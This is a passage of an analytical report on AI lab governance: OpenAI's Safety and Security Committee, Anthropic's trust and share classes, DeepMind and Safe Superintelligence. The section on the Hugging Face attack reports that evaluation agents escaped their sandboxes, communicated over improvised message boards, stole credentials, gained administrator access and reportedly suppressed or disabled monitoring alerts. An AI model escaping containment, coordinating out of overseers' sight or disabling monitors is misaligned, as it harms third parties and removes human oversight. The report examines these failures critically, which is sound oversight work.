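- Senior executives must be available to meet the California office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of material assets and, with some exceptions for acquisitions, any new shares that can elect directors.
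- The company must publish OpenAI's Charter as its guiding principles, including a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how far the committee's authority reaches, because neither the September 2024 board document that defines it nor the approval contract is public. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never described which decisions it counts as concerning safety and security. It is unclear, for instance, whether lobbying and military contracts qualify.

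The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. It also receives extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion, ignoring newly issued shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this right rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The concern is reasonable even though the directors don't receive the money themselves, because they could justify not holding the company back by pointing to the good the charity could do with another hundred billion dollars.

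### How independent the committee is

The best evidence that the committee has an effect is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, challenged OpenAI's shift toward profit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model. It had also asked "many other times" for information or data before its final review, which had caused delays too. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

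This was sworn testimony, and it shows the kind of small step that wasn't available to the 2023 board. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays that caused the company little trouble.

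The committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. When Not For Private Gain reported in September, the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Its known hires worked on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so one shouldn't read too much into his wording. The agreement lets the Foundation's board settle any dispute about resources, so if the committee has no staff of its own, the Foundation has probably not insisted on any.

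Without staff, the committee depends on what the company tells it. Caputo found the same weakness in 2024, when the board relied on warnings from OpenAI's Preparedness Team. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment marking the agreement's first anniversary, lists that team among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years.

The two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the eight directors the Foundation had before the summer of 2026, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. A person on both boards is supposed to supervise the company as a director of the charity and run it as a director of the company. The agreement's remedy is yearly training on the two sets of duties, which the company's own compliance officer helps to deliver.

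Most directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten serving in early September. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Altman has invested in several suppliers and partners. OpenAI can reply that most of the board is independent in the narrow sense, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. Under the agreement, the company's board decides whether any other tie compromises a director's independence.

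### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could break into computers. The models ran as agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Not For Private Gain pieces together the following sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigations and press reports.

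| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in separate sandboxes are exchanging messages on an improvised board by this date. A team at OpenAI notices such messages in May but doesn't understand their significance. |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, and the rebuild happens to wipe the message board. Within days the agents find another way to communicate. |
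| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations. |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. It also reports it to law enforcement. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, publish an independent one. |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.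 OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend, because by then people at OpenAI had connected the strange activity to a particular evaluation and let it run. On July 7 they restarted the evaluations after fixing only part of the problem. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee admitted that similar things had been happening for a while. The coalition takes this as a sign that the attack was foreseeable. It may also help explain why responders didn't treat another odd event as an emergency.

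Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know what the committee did during these two months. If it learned of the escapes in May or June and let the tests continue, it failed at its main task. If nobody told it, the process for informing it failed. That could happen under the agreement, which entitles the chair to whatever safety information the company gives its own board, because neither would hear of a warning that engineers didn't pass on.

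The attack also showed a limit of the power to halt releases. The agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI, so halting a release would not have stopped them. The committee's remit does include how the company develops models, so it could have asked what kept the agents contained and demanded better answers. But it would have needed staff who knew which evaluations were running. The duty to consider only the mission wouldn't have helped much, because it binds directors and committee members, not the employees who kept the evaluations going in June and July.

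### OpenAI's defence and California's lawsuit

OpenAI has since said publicly that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. It also argues that every major laboratory has this problem, and models from Anthropic and Meta have indeed broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain replies that those incidents began with a contractor's configuration mistakes. It says OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found previously unknown flaws in the company's own sandbox, worked together in large numbers and gave early warnings that OpenAI mishandled.

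OpenAI has changed a good deal since July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training clusters with no connection to the live internet, regular tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to break out, and a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company and then to release. OpenAI has also paused some training and held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. METR, which helped investigate the attack, has begun an assessment from inside the company, as OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

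OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying July's recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is useful but limited evidence, because OpenAI knew what to look for, and on June 27 its responders had noticed a problem and let the test continue. A real escape in September is more convincing. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later.

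The committee's place in the new process is less clear. OpenAI writes that its advisory group "may" review decisions about whether a model can advance and that the committee may oversee them. It doesn't commit to getting the committee's approval at any of the three stages. This could just be cautious drafting, but it leaves the committee's role as uncertain as it was in June.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the Foundation, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In a statement quoted in CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack on Hugging Face the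 "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If that report is right, the replay is too optimistic, because recorded agents can't interfere with a new monitor. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over an industry-wide challenge, and pointed to the company's detailed reports and stronger safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

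Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That penalty is tiny for a company of this size unless the court counts a very large number of violations, so the order to change practices matters more. The claims Xinhua describes rest on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, not on breach of the 2025 agreement. But by naming the Foundation as a defendant, Bonta treats the charity as answerable for the company it is supposed to control. That gives any director who saw the committee's work as a formality a reason to take it more seriously.

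### A new director, an overdue answer and a stock-market listing

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He may attend meetings of the company's board but can't vote. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit for alignment research. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

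Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warns of a "meaningful risk" that AI capabilities accelerate quickly and people irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he asks outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

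Christiano gives the Foundation its second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment meets the requirement but calls it the bare minimum at the last minute, although the deadline was still seven weeks away. The agreement's wording supports a better objection. It required "at least one current" Foundation director to serve only there. On a strict reading, someone who was a Foundation director in October 2025 should have left the company's board. The Foundation brought in an outsider instead, so the appointment didn't reduce the overlap. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve on both boards, compared with seven of eight a year earlier. For the committee's day-to-day work, though, an expert who expects serious danger is probably more useful than an existing director who gives up one of two seats.

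The company's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October, counting from the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it when the coalition wrote in September, and it is unclear whether it has since. A useful report would fill many of the gaps described above. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's approval right, disclose the committee's staff numbers and budget, and explain when the committee learned of the escapes and what it did. The agreement requires only that the report "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without providing any of this information.

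A stock-market listing will put more pressure on the arrangement. OpenAI filed the paperwork in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, as Mint reports in *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. It has raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought in its latest private funding round. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts its operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. OpenAI therefore needs investors to stay confident, and halting a release could greatly reduce their confidence.

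The listing needn't weaken the Foundation's legal powers, because public shareholders would buy ordinary shares and only Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors. But selling more shares would dilute the Foundation's stake again and make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director who seems too cautious. The Foundation's board can also choose to give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control of the company, though it would probably have to give California 21 days' notice first. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm before the listing that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive it.

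## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no part of the company, can elect most of its board. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A trust that could never act against a chief executive would do little for safety, though his answer may have reassured investors. No dispute between the trustees and management appears to have become public, so most of the evidence about the trust's strength comes from its rules.

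### The 2023 design

In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this arrangement suits AI companies badly, because many of AI's harms and benefits reach people who never deal with the company. Being a public benefit corporation didn't fix this, because those people still can't hold its directors to account. Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a trust whose purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

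The Class T shares let the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number would rise in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and the trust would elect a majority within four years. Investors got one seat of their own.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which makes it harder for managers or investors to fill the trust with allies. They own no stock in Anthropic and get none of its profits, as the company repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026. With no money at stake, trustees should also have a lower *e* in the race model than shareholders do. But a one-year term gives a trustee little protection from the other trustees, unlike the long Federal Reserve terms that Caputo took as a model.

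Anthropic expected the trust to concentrate on extreme events and not interfere in ordinary business. For example, the trust was supposed to make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush to be first.

The company also called the trust an experiment and kept a way to undo it. Under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic didn't say how large. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the design explain that the required supermajority grows over time because the company will have more experience with the trust and the company's technology will be more powerful.

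### A majority, then a vacancy

The trust reached its majority in 2026, ahead of the 2027 deadline. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, assigns the seven seats as they stood in early October:

- Common shareholders elected two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president.
- Investors elected Yasmin Razavi.
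- The trust had four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth was empty. (Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, so loops infers it by elimination.)

The seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. His departure left the trust with three of the six remaining directors, so for more than four months it lacked the board majority it had the right to elect. The chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

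The trustees also changed quickly. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the trustees in late October. Cuéllar was no longer among them, and one of the five places was vacant. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from the original five.

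### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a plan for five classes of common stock, which separate voting rights from financial rights in different ways. This table combines the filing's cover page with Lichtenberg's account.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on the company's value? |
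|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
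| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |

The "general matters" include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. So investors who buy Class A shares can't outvote the trust on the seats it elects or the founders on the others.

The founders' company, Founder LLC, directs the Class F share by majority vote. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote, so while all seven remain, any four can direct 50.1 percent of Anthropic's votes. If the founders can't form a majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, which would give the decision to the investors the structure is meant to insulate the company from.

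Issuing new shares doesn't weaken Class F, so the founders are better protected from dilution than the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake shrinks with each sale of shares. Lichtenberg notes that the founders could also give away 98 percent of their shares and still control the Class F vote. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent.

Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Normally only one group would come up for election each year, so an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would have to wait to replace all the directors those shares elect. Class T has no expiry date. After Class F ends, the trust would be the most powerful single voter in the company, and public shareholders would gain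 meaningful influence over who fills the minority of seats that the trust doesn't.

### Two board committees

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any laboratory had a board risk committee. Anthropic now has one, called the safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. By loops' count, both hold board seats filled by the trust. The drug industry has long experience of proving that products are safe before selling them, which may help, although neither man built his career on AI safety.

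Reuters names the members but doesn't describe the committee's powers. If the committee can only advise, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a disagreement about a release would have to go to the full board.

The nominating committee matters to the balance of power. Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, which normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

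That committee can reportedly limit the trust. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told the New York Times that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, in a story republished by The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove that fourth director. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' news, so the details may be unreliable, but its account fits Fried's.

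If it is right, calling the trust's directors a majority is slightly misleading. The trust chooses three directors freely, the founders can choose three, and the director with the deciding vote must be acceptable to both. That director could still be independent and careful, but probably wouldn't be someone the founders expected to vote against them.

### If the trust wants a release delayed

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trustees think the company's tests for one dangerous capability were too easy, and they want three more months of testing. The chief executive refuses.

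The trust can't order the delay. It also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because its power works through the directors. The company might not even tell the trust about the release. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain major actions, and loops gives the examples of a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. An ordinary release may not count, so the trustees would probably depend on the directors they had elected for information.

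Next, they would try to persuade those directors to put the delay to a vote. The directors don't have to obey, and might honestly conclude that the tests were good enough. This table shows how the vote could go if the three directors the trust didn't elect support the chief executive.

| Situation | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors want the delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
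| One of the four sides with the chief executive | 3 | 4 | Release |
| The trust removes that director and leaves the seat empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie and releases |
| The trust fills the seat with someone who wants the delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |

The third row assumes that the tie-breaking rule that loops found in the company's pre-listing certificate still applies. Under that rule, the trust needs to replace an uncooperative director, not just remove them. If the director holds the seat that requires the nominating committee's consent, the founders may be able to block both the removal and the replacement.

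The removal could be quick, since the trust is the only holder of Class T, but finding a replacement could take much longer. More than four months after Kreps left, the trust had not filled his seat. The trustees may have felt no urgency, and in an emergency they could choose someone they already trusted. But a company can release a finished model in a day, so a trust that began looking for candidates after the argument started would probably be too late. The trust would be in a much stronger position if it kept every seat filled and had agreed on possible replacements beforehand.

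A board that had voted for the delay could enforce it by dismissing the chief executive. The tie-break would be less of an obstacle, because he would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job. The founders couldn't use Class F to remove the trust's directors in response. They would have to persuade the directors or the staff, or change the trust.

### Who can overrule or amend the trust

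Published accounts of this last option differ, partly because Anthropic changed its rules before the listing. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, a supermajority of stockholders had the power. A later commentary, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that the company's founding legal document contains a "Transfer Approval Threshold", a level of shareholder support needed to amend the provisions about the trust. The commentary treats the lack of anything worse in the document as slightly reassuring.

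According to loops, the certificate as amended in September 2026 had no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. It allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. On this reading, any way to change the trust without its consent had to be in the trust's own agreement. loops expected another amendment just before the listing.

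Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fried's point concerns only one of the four appointments. The two accounts are compatible if the founders have some control over one seat but need the employees' support to overrule the trust as a whole. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, so if Mowshowitz is right, those matters presumably include the trust's future.

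His list of main conclusions gives no voting threshold. If the founders needed only half of the employees' votes, a popular chief executive could probably get them. If they needed 90 percent, slightly more than a tenth of the employees could protect the trust by refusing. Even a 90 percent threshold might not be enough in a crisis, since about 91 percent of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023.

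By Mowshowitz's account, then, founders who have the staff's support have a legal way to win the kind of confrontation that OpenAI's board lost. One can defend this arrangement because a formal vote does less damage than a mass resignation and gives the trustees time to make their case. Anthropic's employees may also be harder to recruit against the trust than OpenAI's were against its board, because some of them are already asking the company to train new models more slowly. But the employees own shares that could lose value if the trust got its way.

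The arrangement removes one earlier worry, that outside investors could veto the safety mission. In June 2026, before the prospectus was public, Gioino (2026) relayed criticism from Harvard Law in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. With Class F in place, outside investors can't win a general vote against the founders. If anyone can veto the mission now, it is more likely to be the founders and staff.

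The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust no longer holds the Class T share. According to Reuters, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose even if the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission. This protection is limited because the new holder would choose most of the directors who apply those rules.

### Critics of the trust

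*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the trust had a board majority, argued that the public facts were consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. The stockholders might never need to act, because trustees who knew they could be overruled might avoid confrontation.

The essay also objected to the secrecy. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, and at the time it hadn't said who was on the board or whether the trust had made its first appointment. The essay took this silence as a sign that the details would look bad, since the company could easily have released a few percentages. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because private companies often keep such agreements confidential out of habit. The later commentary on the certificate,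 also published as *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the unpublished agreement, including a possible power to "enforce" it.

The agreement was still secret when loops wrote in October 2026, three years after the announcement. A separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to appoint directors in a particular way, was also secret. loops thought the listing might make both documents public, but argued that Anthropic should publish them regardless, because the public depends so much on whoever controls such capable models.

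Calling the trust "powerless" is probably too strong. Even if the founders and employees can overrule it, they have to organise a vote first, and the trust's directors can act in the meantime. A listed company must also disclose a director's departure within days, so the founders would find it hard to defeat the trust quietly. The critics are more persuasive about deterrence. If the founders can win a confrontation, trustees have a reason to save their power for a case so alarming that the staff would take their side, and a dispute over a three-month delay for better tests might not be alarming enough.

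Critics also question the trustees' backgrounds. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The original five included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The four serving in late October 2026 were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay critical of Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about at least one director the trust appointed.

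A trustee's job is mostly choosing directors, which doesn't require being able to build a model, and Bernanke has made unpopular decisions in an independent institution. But in the example above, the trustees had to recognise that a test was too easy. Without an expert of their own, they would need outside advice or have to rely on the company's view of its own tests. They could fix this without changing any rules by appointing an expert to the vacant fifth place.

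### The stock-market listing

Anthropic set its final IPO price on November 18, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

| Term | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Price per share | $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 |
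| Shares sold | About 980 million: 956 million by Anthropic and more than 23 million by the founders |
| Money raised | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to technology companies |
| Value of the company at $83 | About $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion if one counts shares it may still have to issue |
| First day of trading | Opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 |
| Limits on selling | Up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 days for founders and large holders, with exceptions |

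It was the largest initial public offering on record. The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy more shares, which could raise the proceeds of the public offering to as much as $93.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic warned investors about the structure before they bought the shares. In its prospectus, the company cautions that it may make decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests and lower the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which drew on an early copy. The company also says it could delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The best argument for the arrangement is that managers can hold back a profitable model knowing that shareholders can't replace them over a bad quarter,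 and investors who were warned have less reason to feel cheated.

Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told the New York Times that he expects the company to choose safety over money and agrees with that priority. He said few of the investment managers who called him before the listing asked about governance. They may have accepted the mission or assumed it would never cost them much.

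Glenn Davis, who directs a council of large pension funds and other institutional investors, objected that the founders are ultimately accountable to themselves. His members mostly worry about returns, but this lack of accountability is also a problem for the public, because insulation from shareholders lets the founders be careful but doesn't require it. Fried said that the changes made before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority, though he didn't think they fundamentally changed how Anthropic is governed.

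The founders also have strong financial interests. They own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If they all keep their pledges to give away 80 percent, they will still have about $30 billion between them, or more than $4 billion each. They have non-financial reasons to want Anthropic to win too, such as the belief that it is more careful than its rivals. A founder who believes this may have a high *e* in the race model even after giving everything away.

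Mowshowitz finds signs of this in the prospectus, which treats using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. The company accepts outside evaluators but won't slow its progress unilaterally. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. It may understate the founders' willingness because a prospectus is partly a sales document.

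Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could afford a short delay. At the end of September, before the listing, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases to pay for within the next 12 months. Losing some sales while it ran better tests for three months would hardly threaten its survival. A long halt would be much harder. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion in total, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. To pay for this, Anthropic has to grow very quickly or keep raising money from investors, who can refuse even if they have few votes.

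## Laboratories kept apart from product revenue

Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders, but they still need customers and investors to pay for the company's computers. A laboratory that sold nothing would avoid some of this commercial pressure, provided somebody else funded it. Google funded DeepMind for years, venture capitalists fund Safe Superintelligence, and some researchers want governments to fund a joint laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead argues, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), for leaving the work to companies and letting people all over the world buy their shares.

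### DeepMind's bid for independence from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a British company that wanted to build AGI, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal it agreed to create an AI ethics board, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Three years later the public still knew so little about the board that the Guardian ran an article headed *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

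DeepMind may have had stronger protection in private. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* cites a magazine profile that describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The contract reportedly stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. All three DeepMind founders were rumoured to sit on this board. Much of this seems to come from one anonymous person who knew about the deal, so it's hard to say how strong the contract was.

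If the account is right, DeepMind had won control over AGI, which didn't exist yet, while Google supplied the money and computers. Someone would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. Suppose DeepMind had built a model that wrote software better than most engineers but couldn't plan a scientific experiment. Google could have said the model wasn't AGI and put it into its products, then done the same with a slightly more general one. OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar right over AGI, and lost it in the 2025 restructuring.

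In practice, DeepMind had considerable financial freedom. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, was tightening its spending in 2019, DeepMind seemed exempt. But this freedom depended on Alphabet's goodwill. DeepMind's commercial health work had already moved to a Google division in 2018, which raised fears about privacy.

DeepMind's managers wanted a firmer guarantee. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. A board of the parent company's executives is a poor check on that company, and it isn't clear whether this one replaced the board in the earlier contract.

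In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep up in the AI race. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who now led the combined group, told staff in a memo (Google DeepMind, 2023) that they needed to work "with greater speed" and simplify how they made decisions. He brought a vice-president of product into his leadership team and announced a Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. He also promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but didn't mention the ethics board.

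One can defend the merger on safety grounds. If DeepMind had left, Google Brain might have built Google's strongest models without it, and a careful laboratory with few computers might have had little influence. Hassabis now leads the work that matters most, but as an employee of Alphabet, and the graders of the 2026 AI Safety Index couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. DeepMind's freedom shrank when AI went from being a long-term bet for Google to an urgent part of its business.

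### Safe Superintelligence and its investors

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until its superintelligence was ready.

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. CTech reported that the company then had about 20 employees and had released no models or demonstrations. Even its investors had seen little of the research, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder cites.

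Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia were among the investors in Safe Superintelligence, Reuters reported in *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Alphabet also sells Safe Superintelligence access to its AI chips. These deals give the company computing power without customers, but make it dependent on Alphabet, which is building superintelligence itself.

Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Having no product evidently doesn't stop a richer rival from hiring a laboratory's leaders. Komo's undated profile *What is Safe Superintelligence?* puts the staff at about 50 and still lists no product or revenue.

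Safe Superintelligence's plan removes some kinds of pressure, since the company has no launch dates to meet or paying customers to keep happy. It can also use all its chips for research. In Gan's scenario, a racing laboratory uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 5 percent for safety. Safe Superintelligence can put the customers' share to other uses, but no public rule requires it to choose safety over stronger models.

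Its investors still expect a return. Those who bought at a $32 billion valuation need the company to be worth at least $320 billion to make ten times their money, and more if it issues new shares. The company has no other revenue, so that value has to come from expectations about its final product. The investors also have the high *e* of shareholders who could lose everything to a rival.

Safe Superintelligence may also need more money long before it builds a superintelligence. The $3 billion it raised in those two rounds would cover OpenAI's operating losses for about 25 days at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Safe Superintelligence has far fewer staff and no users to serve, so its money should last much longer, but training a superintelligence will probably be expensive. OpenAI also started out with no need to earn a return, but it was looking for investors within four years.

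If Safe Superintelligence runs short of money, it can impress investors with a demonstration, sell a product early or sell itself. Having no product therefore mostly postpones commercial pressure. The pressure could return at a particularly bad time, when the company is close to finishing a dangerous system.

### Learning without users

A company with no users also misses faults that users would have found by trying things its testers never thought of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) argues that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, partly on the evidence that models have misbehaved "in the wild" as well as in laboratories. A company can't gather evidence of misbehaviour in the wild from a model that outsiders never use.

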